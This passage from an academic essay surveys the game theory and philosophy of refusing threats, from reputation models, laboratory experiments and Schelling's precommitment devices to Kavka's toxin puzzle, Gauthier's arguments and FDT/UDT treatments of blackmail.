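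The third condition fails, and the induction goes through, only if it is common knowledge that the target is ordinary, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Milgrom and Roberts give a small example in which a defender faces two entrants in turn. Fighting costs the defender 0.2, and keeping an entrant out is worth 1. Both entrants know that the defender is ordinary, but the defender thinks there is an even chance that the second is unsure. If the defender gives way to the first entrant, the second will certainly come in, and the defender gets nothing. If it fights, an unsure second entrant stays out, so the defender expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The defender would therefore fight, and the first entrant, foreseeing this, stays out even though it knows that the defender is ordinary.

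This makes the argument stronger than it may first appear. Even if all of a government's enemies are sure that it would rather pay than lose a hostage, it may still refuse, because it can't be certain that they are all sure.

Onlookers must also be able to tell from the response what kind of target they are facing. In the basic model, a single concession settles the question. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputation easy to destroy, which is part of why it is so valuable. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, developed a version in which any act may go wrong by accident, as when a debtor's cheque is lost in the mail, so no single act settles what kind of person someone is. A debtor with a good record may get a reminder where one with a bad record gets a visit from the collection agency. Similarly, the reputation of a target with a long history of refusal might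 survive one concession, provided that onlookers could believe it was a lapse.

Threateners can have reputations too. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a single entrant returns many times and may itself be tough, meaning it would rather enter and fight than stay out. The two sides play a game of chicken. In each round, a player who is not tough gives in with some small probability and otherwise holds out for another round, so both may take losses for a long time. The side with the weaker reputation tends to give in first, but the stakes also matter. In the continuous-time version with Selten's payoffs, a defender with a 1 per cent chance of being tough is evenly matched with an entrant whose chance is about 4.6 per cent. When only one side expects many more encounters, the other has little reason to bluff and will not fight hard. A state has this advantage against a series of amateur kidnappers,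 but not against an organisation that kidnaps for a living.

### Laboratory tests

Economists began to test these ideas with paid volunteers in the 1980s. The earliest experiment described here concerned a reputation for trustworthiness, which has the same structure as a reputation for toughness. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had a borrower face eight lending decisions in a row. Most borrowers earned more from a single loan by keeping the money, but the experimenters gave a small, announced proportion of borrowers payoffs that made repaying better. According to the theory, ordinary borrowers should repay early on, to pass for honest ones, and default more often as the end approaches.

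After many repetitions of the eight-round game, the subjects did roughly that. But borrowers kept repaying for longer, and more often, than they should have. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders arrived with a "homemade" belief, which added 17 percentage points to the chance the experimenters had given them that a borrower would prefer to repay.

That explanation did not generalise well. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Neral and Ochs (1992) obtained much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the original payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, their subjects responded systematically in the opposite direction to the one the theory implies. The homemade belief they estimated from their own data was also of a different size. Schmidt reanalysed data from both experiments and found that some modified versions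 of the theory fitted a single experiment well, but the amount of modification needed varied from one design to the next, so the correction is not much use for predicting what kidnappers will do.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game itself, with one defender meeting eight different entrants in turn. Ordinary defenders often fought in the early periods, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no tough defenders. With no tough types, and everyone aware of it, Selten's induction should apply and nobody should fight. The subjects instead behaved as Selten said he himself would. They may have had their own doubts about one another, or they may not have reasoned backward from the end. Jung and colleagues rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more specific predictions. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that the design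 left players so few options that its results are weak evidence about real markets, and they describe the evidence from a richer classroom version as mixed.

Tingley and Walter, two political scientists interested in whether governments gain by standing firm, ran the closest test of the conditions listed above in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011). Each defender at Princeton's laboratory met either four or eight challengers, and one defender in three was a "committed" type that always did better by fighting. An ordinary defender received 300 points if the challenger stayed out, 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Defenders chose their response before learning whether the challenger had entered. Every group played the whole sequence four times.

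| | Theory | What subjects did |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant, four-entrant game | About 36% enter | More than 80% entered |
| First three entrants, eight-entrant game | None enter | Most entered at first, fewer by the third |
| Ordinary defenders against the first entrant, eight-entrant game | All fight | Most gave way |
| Ordinary defenders near the end | Fight less and less | Most who had not yet given way fought until the last entrant |

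The results supported the central idea. Challengers who could see that a defender had backed down were much more likely to enter. Defenders who fought the first challenger earned less in that round but more in later ones. In a separate one-shot version, where nobody was watching, ordinary defenders chose to fight only 8 per cent of the time, so people in the repeated game were not fighting simply because they disliked giving way.

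Defenders with eight challengers ahead of them had more to gain from an early fight than those with four, yet they were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first challenger. This result doesn't support Milgrom and Roberts's expectation that people invest more in a reputation the more often they can use it, at least between four and eight challengers. The comparison with the one-shot game suggests that subjects considered whether they would face later challengers but paid little attention to how many.

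Some of this was inexperience. Defenders fought the first challenger more often as they repeated the game, and one wrote afterwards that the value of doing so "took a while to figure out". But even on the fourth run, about half of the ordinary defenders with eight challengers gave way to the first. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation, and some gave reasons that concerned only the current round. One advised, "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time". These subjects left out consequences of their own acts, so they were not following act-level reasoning as the previous section defined it.

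Given defenders like these, the early challengers had reason to enter. They resemble the entrant in Milgrom and Roberts's model who tests a firm that might always share. Tingley and Walter suggest that many challengers guessed some defenders would give in, though a few may also have resented a game that gave the defender 300 points and them 95 if they stayed out.

The defenders who fought for too long are harder to explain. Jung and colleagues had seen the same thing. Half of their inexperienced ordinary defenders who had not yet given way fought the second-to-last entrant. People lose little by a mistake at that stage, so they may not learn from it. Tingley and Walter also think that some subjects disliked being seen as weak and gave way only when no later challenger would find out. Someone who feels that way is partly the tough type already, so the challengers would be right to have their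 small doubt.

In a more recent experiment, Edlin, Roux and colleagues (*Hunting Unicorns?*, 2019) found that the prospect of price cuts after entry kept a rival out and let the established firm keep charging monopoly prices. This is further evidence that an expected response can deter, but the experiment involved only one established firm and one potential entrant, so it is weaker evidence about what onlookers learn.

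None of these games quite reproduces extortion. Their rules fixed the losses from a fight in advance, whereas a kidnapper decides after a refusal whether to harm the hostage, and may consider how his next victim's family will react. The sums were also small (Tingley and Walter's subjects took home between $18 and $30), and a defender lost 90 points by fighting, while deterring one challenger was worth 140. To be as willing to refuse, a target who must risk a life to discourage the next demand would need far more confidence that someone is watching and will be deterred.

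## Binding yourself in advance, or keeping to a plan without being bound

A reputation for refusing takes time to build, and it deters later threateners only if they can see what the target did. A target with no record, or one whose dealings stay secret, can try precommitment instead. If the precommitment works, the target will refuse even when it considers only the threat at hand, because giving in has become impossible or worse than refusing.

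Suppose the target in the simple game, facing certain punishment if she refuses, has signed a contract that fines her 60 if she ever pays. Paying would now cost her 70 instead of 10, and refusing still costs 50, so she will refuse. A threatener who has seen the contract puts the chance of payment near zero, well below the 0.4 he needs, and leaves her alone. A fine of 30 would be worse than no fine, because paying would cost her 40, which is still less than 50. The threats would continue, and each would cost her four times as much as before.

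Even with the larger fine, a threatener who has not heard of it may still threaten her. She will then lose 50, when she would have lost only 10 without the contract. If she would certainly be threatened without the contract, it is worth signing only if it cuts the chance of a threat below one in five.

### Schelling's devices

Schelling's essay on bargaining, which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the main ways to bind yourself in advance. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school, from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than from the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

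The most direct way to bind yourself is to give up the option that the threatener wants you to take. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and banks put time locks on their vaults. A robber gains nothing by frightening someone who cannot comply, however much harm he could do. A compulsory secret ballot also protects voters, because they can't prove to a bully how they voted. These devices fail if the robber misses the sign or doesn't believe it.

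When the option of giving in can't be removed, a contract can make it expensive. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and the third party has reason to accept, since he gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000. A kidnapper could put similar pressure on whoever was entitled to collect a family's fine for paying a ransom. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

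A target can also hand the decision to an agent. The agent may have instructions that he cannot change in time, like a buyer's representative whose board of directors will not meet again for several months. Threatening him is useless because he has no authority to pay. An agent may also have his own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than its customer can, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. By the same logic, someone who faces only one threat can hand the case to a firm that handles hundreds and so has a reason to refuse that the victim lacks. The arrangement fails if the threatener can reach the victim directly and the victim can still overrule the agent. The agent may also refuse when the victim would much rather have given in.

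Publicly staking your reputation on a position gives you more to lose by conceding. Schelling's examples include diplomats who arrange to face charges of appeasement over every small concession, and union officials who persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less than $2 an hour. The tactic works only if the audience knows both what the negotiator vowed and what he accepted, so the other side can defeat it by keeping the settlement secret or hard to interpret. If management replaces part of a wage rise with benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, the members can't tell whether their officials backed down. Schelling thought a stand on principle was more convincing than a stand on a number, because it is hard to explain why one would hold out for $2.07 but not for $2.02.

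Finally, a threat has to reach its target, so there is no point in threatening someone who is known to be out of reach. Negotiators can be out of reach on a single subject. If two countries meet to discuss tariffs on cheese and cars, and one delegation has no authority even to consider other goods, the other can't extract a concession by threatening a punitive tariff on those goods. Cutting communication fails when the threatener doesn't realise that his messages aren't arriving, because he commits himself to a threat the target never hears and then carries it out. Schelling described two people who bargain by letter, each bound as soon as he signs. Both may sign before the other's letter arrives, which commits them to incompatible positions.

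Like a show of obstinacy, these devices must be in place and visible before the threatener commits himself. Schelling found it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, since most available methods are ambiguous or work only occasionally. If a device fails to prevent the threat, both sides would like a way out before the threatener carries out the threat. But each way out leads to a different settlement, so they may be unable to agree on one.

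### A pledge never to negotiate

Governments often try to bind themselves with only a public pledge. The United States and Israel have both declared that they will never negotiate with terrorists who take hostages. If the terrorists believe this and want only concessions, they have no reason to take hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to commit itself this way.

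In their game, as *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) summarises it, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which affects the chance that an attempt to seize hostages will fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses. When it pledges not to concede, it does not know how bad the consequences of refusing will be, because that depends on who is taken. If the hostages are important enough, refusing is worse for the government than conceding, and it regrets its pledge. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

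Kidnappers can take advantage of this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a government loses 100 by conceding, including its losses from the kidnappings this will encourage. It keeps its pledge if it would lose 60 by refusing, but breaks it if it would lose 200. The kidnappers gain 50 from a concession, lose 5 if they hold hostages and get nothing for them, and lose 20 if the seizure fails.

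| Kidnappers' plan | Chance that the seizure succeeds | Chance that the government then concedes | Kidnappers' average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take whoever is easiest to reach | 0.5 | 0.1 | −9.75 |
| Pick more important victims | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.25 |
| Pick important victims who have better guards | 0.4 | 0.5 | −3 |

A pledge that the government would keep for nine out of ten random groups of hostages can therefore protect ordinary travellers but still give kidnappers a reason to target the people the government would find hardest to abandon. Guards can partly make up for the pledge's weakness, which is why Lapan and Sandler studied security spending and negotiation together.

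They found that a pledge works only if the terrorists believe it, the government knows in advance what losses a refusal would bring, the terrorists gain only from concessions, and security is good enough to prevent successful seizures. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice. Terrorists who want publicity or martyrdom may attack even if they are sure of getting nothing else. Governments also break their word. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three hostages in the Irangate affair of 1985–86, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren held at Maalot in May 1974.

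The remedy in this literature is to take away the government's discretion, such as through a constitutional amendment or a heavy punishment for conceding. Laws that forbid ransom payments take away the same discretion from families and firms. In the example above, where refusing costs the government 200, the punishment would have to cost it more than 100 to keep it to its pledge. Whoever has the power to waive the punishment would then come under the same pressure to save the hostages.

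### Kavka's puzzles

If the devices are expensive or unreliable, a target might resolve to refuse without them. But that resolution doesn't change the consequences of paying or refusing. The philosopher Gregory Kavka examined this difficulty for nuclear deterrence in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He imagined a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and do no good. Kavka argued that it could be right for the defender to intend something that would be wrong to do. He added that a rational and good person who knew retaliation would be wrong could not form the intention, so it might even be right for her to corrupt herself until she could.

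Lewis observed in *Devil's Bargains* that the paradox disappears if there will be some reason to carry out the act when the time comes. Someone who has staked his reputation on retaliating has a reason to retaliate, so Schelling's devices avoid Kavka's problem. A target who resolves to refuse, with no device and nobody watching, still faces the problem, because her resolution helps her only before a threat arrives and the harm from refusing comes afterwards.

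Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same issue without the moral stakes. A wealthy scholar will put $1 million in your bank account at midnight if he then believes that you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting people's intentions, and what you do in the morning will not affect the money. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink the toxin once the money had been paid or withheld. If you foresee this, you can't sincerely intend to drink it, even if you badly want the million.

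The million in Kavka's puzzle corresponds to avoiding threats, and the illness to the harm a refuser suffers if somebody threatens her anyway. But someone who keeps to the plan in Kavka's puzzle always has to drink, whereas a refuser whose policy works perfectly never has to refuse anyone.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argued that you should drink the toxin. He imagined you spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as evidence of your intention, the million dollars would be well worth a miserable night. Making up your mind to drink would earn the same money without the night on the couch. Gauthier expected an objector to agree that you should make up your mind to drink if you could, but to insist that drinking would still be irrational. He replied that, on this view, a rational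 person has to find a way around her own rationality.

### Carrying out the plan because it was the best plan

Gauthier had made a more general argument in 1984, in a defence of nuclear deterrence. If it was rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry it out in any situation you allowed for when you adopted it. Suppose a target in the simple game is sure to be threatened unless she resolves to refuse, and that resolving cuts the chance to one in ten. Her expected loss falls from 10 to 5. If the threat comes anyway, Gauthier's argument implies that she should refuse and lose 50, because she knew this might happen when she adopted the plan and the plan was still her best one.

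Lewis agreed that intending to retaliate could be rational, but denied that retaliating would be. According to Parfit, Gauthier replied that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the acts it requires. Parfit thought such a policy requires only the intention to retaliate. Retaliation happens only if deterrence has failed, when it is too late to help. A person can therefore welcome the intention and still regard acting on it as an irrational side effect.

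The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar position, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He compared three ways of handling a plan you will later be tempted to drop. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best and then drops it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, and either settles for a plan he will keep or spends resources on a device to hold him to the better one. A resolute chooser adopts the better plan and carries it out. McClennen's case for resolution is practical, since the resolute chooser gets the benefit of the better plan without spending resources on the device. In the simple game, he would not need a contract or a fine.

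A resolute person can do without a binding device only if other people can recognise his resolve. Gauthier's examples assume that the other person is a good judge of sincerity and that the speaker is a poor liar, which may be true of neighbours. A kidnapper who picks a stranger from a list of company directors can't tell a resolute target from one who only claims to be, but he can see a time lock or read a statute. A target who needs no help keeping to a plan may therefore still need a device to convince others that she will keep to it.

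### Gauthier's retreat

By 1994 Gauthier thought his argument about deterrence had overlooked what people learn when a threat fails. A threatener makes a threat because she believes it is her best course. Once the target has ignored it, she knows she would have done better to say nothing, even if her original belief was reasonable. If she then carries out the threat, she acts against that knowledge.

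He replaced the argument with a test for commitments that have become burdensome. You compare how well you expect your life to go if you keep the commitment with how well you would have expected it to go if you had made no such commitment. If keeping it leaves you at least as well off, you keep it. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish and you do whatever is best from now on.

In one of his examples, two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. The farmer whose crops ripen first will get help with his harvest only if he can sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help with hers. He is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, he gains nothing by keeping his word. But even if he helps her, he will be better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone, so by this test he should help.

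The test compares keeping a commitment with having made none, not with having made the best one. If you offer $100 for something that is worth $100 to you, then realise that the owner would have taken $50, you should still pay. You made a poor bargain, but you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. If people knew that you dropped any commitment you could have improved on, they would not rely on your offers.

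Threats usually fail this test. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops contributing, and the neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer carries out the threat, neither of them has a usable lane. If he had never made it, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. Carrying out a single failed threat normally leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it, so a rational person who knows this can't sincerely make the threat.

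Gauthier admitted that the test could also prevent useful agreements. In his example, the first farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. If he exchanges help, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. But under the test he need not keep the promise if the bad outcome occurs, because 0 is less than 5, and his neighbour can foresee this. An exchange in which he returns her help only four times in five is worth 8 to her, less than the 9 she gets by harvesting alone. She turns him down, although an unconditional promise would have been worth 10 to her.

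Gauthier's solution was to apply the test to a whole policy. A firm that answers every price cut by a competitor with one of its own may lose money on a particular occasion, even after counting the benefit to its reputation. It should still retaliate if it is better off than it would have been without the policy. This makes some threats rational again, but not those he called apocalyptic, which would be so disastrous to carry out that they would wipe out everything the policy had gained or could be expected to gain. No rational person could sincerely include such a threat in a policy.

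### A refuser who is threatened anyway

Gauthier mentioned resistance to threats only in passing, as a policy that may be the rational response to a would-be threatener. If his test is applied to a single encounter, a target who had resolved to refuse should pay, because she would lose 50 by keeping her resolution but would have lost only 10 if she had never made it.

A policy of refusing can still be worth keeping after it fails to deter a threat. In the earlier example of twelve possible threateners a year, a target known to pay loses 120, while one known to refuse loses 50, from a single mistaken threat. When that threat arrives, the refuser compares 50 with 120 and refuses. If she considered only this one act, she would pay, because nobody else will find out and the other eleven have already decided to leave her alone. The table adds a year with more mistakes and a year with a much greater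 harm. In the last row, she had put the chance of a mistaken threat at one in five when she adopted the policy, so her expected loss was 100.

| When the threat arrives | Loss if she refuses | Loss if she had never planned to refuse | Act-level reasoning | Gauthier in 1984 | Gauthier in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 50 | 10 | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| First mistaken threat of the year | 50 | 120 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
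| Third mistaken threat of the year | 150 | 120 | Pay | Refuse, if she had allowed for three | Pay |
| One mistaken threat, with a harm of 500 | 500 | 120 | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

The last row shows a weakness in the 1994 test. A target who follows it will pay once the threatened harm exceeds everything her policy saves, so a threatener has a reason to threaten her with ruin if he can do so credibly. He would gain nothing by threatening greater harm if she always refused. She can raise the limit by counting the savings over more years. Ten years of refusal would save her 1,200, enough to outweigh a loss of 500, but perhaps not the loss of her life.

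Parfit's woman on the desert island, threatened with death over a coconut, is in the position described in the last row unless her policy has already saved her life. A less crude policy would have been to ignore threats except where doing so would be disastrous. Parfit quotes Gauthier's answer that any such exception might have made the policy less valuable in advance. This is plausible, since threateners who know of an exception know what to threaten. But anyone who follows the 1994 test has an exception of this kind.

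### Bratman's objection

Gauthier noted that the philosopher Michael Bratman disagreed with him about the toxin. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman argued that plans should have some stability because people have too little time to reconsider everything and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. That is a reason not to reopen a settled question without cause, but it does not follow that you should choose what you can see is worse once you have reopened it.

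By the morning, the million is either in your account or it isn't. Drinking the toxin can't change that and would only make you ill for a day. Bratman later suggested asking whether you would be glad afterwards that you had kept to your plan. You usually would be if you had planned to stop at one glass of wine and did, but you would probably regret drinking the toxin when the money was already in the bank. The same objection applies to the refuser in the second row of the table, because refusing the twelfth person won't keep away the other eleven, who have already made up their minds.

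In the best reply, a defender of Gauthier grants that drinking the toxin doesn't bring in the money, but denies that a way of deliberating should be judged only by the acts it recommends, because it also affects which intentions a person can sincerely form. Someone who reasons as Bratman recommends, and knows it, can't intend to drink and so never gets the million. The person who drinks gets the million and a day's illness, and is better off overall. Saying that she should ignore how she got the money when she decides whether to drink assumes that only later effects can give her a reason, which is the point in dispute.

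This reply is more convincing for the toxin and the harvest than for threats. The farmer knows that his assurance worked, because he has received the help it was meant to get. Someone with a policy of refusing threats has to act on it only when it has just failed to stop someone, and to justify keeping it she must point to threats that nobody made, which she can rarely count. She can't tell whether refusing passes Gauthier's test unless she has some idea how many people considered threatening her and decided against it.

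## Choosing the policy rather than the act

By Gauthier's 1994 test, a refuser who is threatened anyway should keep to her policy only if it has left her better off. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, and Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Under both theories, however, she should refuse if refusing was the best policy on average, counting the threats it would prevent. She needs no contract or audience, and it doesn't matter how well the policy has worked so far.

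### The two rules

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case in which these theories disagree with CDT. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. CDT favours taking both boxes. *Functional Decision Theory* sets the predictor's accuracy at 99 per cent. Under FDT, the agent reasons that the predictor made its forecast by modelling how she decides. If her way of deciding leads her to take only the closed box, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it leads her to take both, she can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes only the closed box.

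The two rules look alike in symbols. Under CDT, an agent who has observed x chooses the act a that maximises

E[V | do(Act = a), x].

Under FDT, she chooses the a that maximises

E[V | do(F(x) = a)].

V is the value of the outcome, and F(x) is the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x. The "do" means that she sets one variable by hand and recalculates only what depends on it. Setting the act changes only the act's effects, whereas setting the output of her procedure changes both her act and any forecast that someone made by modelling the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. It makes no sense to imagine one of them giving a different answer while the other still shows 7,336, although if both happen to be pink, it is easy to imagine one of them green.

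A CDT agent takes the observation x as given, while an FDT agent uses it only to identify which output she is choosing. The FDT agent can therefore consider how that output affects her chance of observing x. Even after receiving a blackmail letter, she can treat the fact that refusers seldom receive such letters as a reason to refuse.

UDT gets there more directly. A policy π assigns an act to everything the agent might observe, and she follows the policy that maximises

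Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

P(w) is the probability she gave to each course of events w before observing anything, and U(w, π) is how well w goes for someone who follows π. The researcher Abram Demski describes this standard in a comment on the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He adds that, for a single decision-maker, UDT amounts to dropping subgame perfection. A plan may then include an act that would be a poor response at some point in the game, as long as the whole plan does best.

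Levinstein and Soares (2020) set out FDT in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and describe it as a generalisation of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, though as far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

Neither CDT nor FDT simply recommends the act that would be the best news. *Functional Decision Theory* illustrates this with a homeowner who has heard a rumour that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to ask for $1,000, explaining that he sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't. Paying would be good news about the house, but it can't affect whether there are termites, so both theories recommend refusing.

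The theories that favour refusing threats also favour paying in some cases. In one thought experiment, a driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and will take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but is very good at detecting lies. If the hitchhiker follows causal decision theory (CDT), she would have no reason to pay once she was safe, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her there. If she follows functional decision theory (FDT), she would pay, so the driver takes her. The same reasoning leads her to refuse a blackmailer who can foresee her answer.

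### Mechanical blackmail

In the mechanical blackmail problem, a program will cost the victim and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each unless the victim pays $1,000. A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because the program is already running.

Under FDT, she compares what would have happened from the start if her decision procedure led her to pay with what would have happened if it led her to refuse. The blackmailer foresees her choice in either case. If she would pay, the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer leaves her alone and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

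A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens someone who would refuse, so that person never suffers the threatened harm. A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would gladly pay to bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer predicts her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. They also object that, by CDT's own standard, people should stop using CDT for future problems of this kind, which they think disqualifies it as the correct theory of rational choice.

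### How good the threatener's predictions must be

Real threateners make mistakes, so a refuser will sometimes receive a threat. Suppose the threatener is right about each target with probability r, whether the target would pay or refuse. She threatens everyone she expects to pay, and punishes every refusal. A payer then receives a threat with probability r and loses rD on average. A refuser receives one with probability 1 − r and loses (1 − r)H. Refusing is the better policy only if

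(1 − r)H < rD, which rearranges to r > H/(H + D).

The table applies this to the earlier examples and to Schwarz's victim, who can avoid ruin by paying $1. Schwarz doesn't put a figure on ruin, so the table uses $1 million as an assumed value.

| Example | Demand | Harm | Refusing is the better policy if the threatener is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein's virus | $100 million | $150 million | 60% of the time |
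| Simple game | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 91% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Schwarz's $1 demand | $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

In the simple game, a target who follows FDT should pay a threatener who is right four times in five, because if she refused, she would lose more from mistaken threats than she saved. People often say, wrongly, that someone who follows FDT should never give in to threats. Newcomb's problem may encourage this mistake, because the same calculation there favours taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Someone who wrongly takes one box loses only $1,000, but a target who refuses a mistaken threat can lose a thousand times what she would have paid.

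Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a blackmailer who always recognises a payer but mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs the victim $900 on average, less than the $1,000 she would pay, so she should refuse. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 and she should pay. (The paper prints this second rate as 0.011 per cent, apparently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) In general, refusing is the better policy when refusers receive threats less than D/H times as often as payers do. This ratio is one fifth in the simple game and one thousandth in mechanical blackmail.

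Threats can be profitable when the threatener's predictions are still too inaccurate for refusal to benefit the target. Suppose half of all targets would pay, and a threatener predicts whether each one would with accuracy r. If she threatens only those she expects to pay, she collects from a share r of them, and in the simple game she gains if that share is above 0.4. She therefore gains even by guessing, which is right half the time, but a target does better by refusing only if her predictions are right at least 83 per cent of the time.

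This changes if many targets decide in the same way. When r is 0.7 and half the targets would pay, the threatener collects from 70 per cent of those she threatens. If only a fifth would pay, she collects from 37 per cent and has no reason to continue. Under FDT, a target can count this effect if the other targets use the same decision procedure, because they will then refuse if she does. Under CDT, a target can count it only if her refusal influences the others.

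For FDT to recommend refusing, the forecast has to depend on how the target decides as well as being accurate. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both, and who predicts by nationality. Such predictions can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. On the most natural reading of FDT, MacAskill argues, they rest only on a correlation, so FDT gives the same advice as CDT. A kidnapper who chooses victims from a district where families usually pay is forecasting in the same way. A family there that followed FDT might have to pay him, however accurate his forecast was.

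Demski replies that people in a group may behave alike because of a shared cause. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a story they heard as children, imagining one of them choosing differently may mean imagining the rest of that tenth doing so too. He concedes that this connection may be too weak to change the forecast, and he isn't sure one should take only one box against such a crude predictor anyway.

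It is also unclear when two things are running the same procedure. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. Whether it is doing the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means in that country. Schwarz adds that imagining a fixed procedure with a different output means imagining that a mathematical truth is false, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The calculations above avoid the difficulty by assuming a value for r, but a real victim would first have to decide whether the blackmailer's forecast depended on her decision procedure at all.

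### Conceding just often enough

A policy can also allow giving in some of the time. Yudkowsky explained one such rule in a work of fiction where children divide twelve sweets. One child proposes a division, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose a 6–6 split is fair and the proposer asks for 7, leaving 5. The other child should accept slightly less than 6/7 of the time. The proposer then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so he would have done better to propose the fair split. If he asks for 8, she should accept slightly less than 6/8 of the time.

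At the 6/7 limit, the child who follows the rule expects 5 × 6/7, or about 4.3 sweets. Once the proposer has made his offer, that is about 0.7 fewer than the 5 she would get by always accepting, but more than she would get by rejecting every unfair offer, which would leave her with nothing.

The same rule can be applied to a game of chicken. If both drivers hold their course, each gets −100. If only one swerves, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 0. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2. Suppose one driver instead commits himself to holding his course. If the other swerves with probability s, the committed driver expects 5s − 100(1 − s), which is less than the 2 he would get from the coin toss when s is below 102/105. So the other driver should swerve just under 102/105 of the time, or about 97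 per cent.

Her rule gives her a 3 per cent chance of a crash with each driver who commits. If she swerves exactly 97 per cent of the time, her expected payoff against such a driver is −3.97, compared with −1 if she always swerved. But if the rule persuades drivers to accept the coin toss, she gets 2 from each of them instead of −1. She does better than by always swerving as long as no more than about half of the drivers commit themselves anyway.

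In extortion, the fair outcome is that nobody makes a threat, so the target should keep the chance of paying just low enough to make threats unprofitable. The table shows what a target loses by following this rule if they receive a demand anyway.

| Demand | Concede slightly less than | Average result of following the rule | Always conceding | Never conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 sweets | 86% of the time | 4.3 | 5 | 0 |
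| Chicken | 97% | −3.8 | −1 | −100 |
| Simple extortion game | 40% | −34 | −10 | −50 |
| Mechanical blackmail | 99.9% | −$2,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

In the last row, a victim who pays 998 times in 1,000 still leaves the blackmailer with an average loss of about $1,000 per threat, because each refusal costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. In principle, a tiny chance of refusal deters her as well as certain refusal would, and makes a mistaken threat far less costly to the victim. But the blackmailer has to be able to tell this victim from one who always pays, and a victim who never pays is much easier to recognise.

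The blackmailer must also be unable to predict the victim's random choice. Otherwise she would send letters only when the victim was going to pay. And the victim has to know roughly what a threat costs the blackmailer and what it could earn her, in order to work out how often to give in without making threats profitable.

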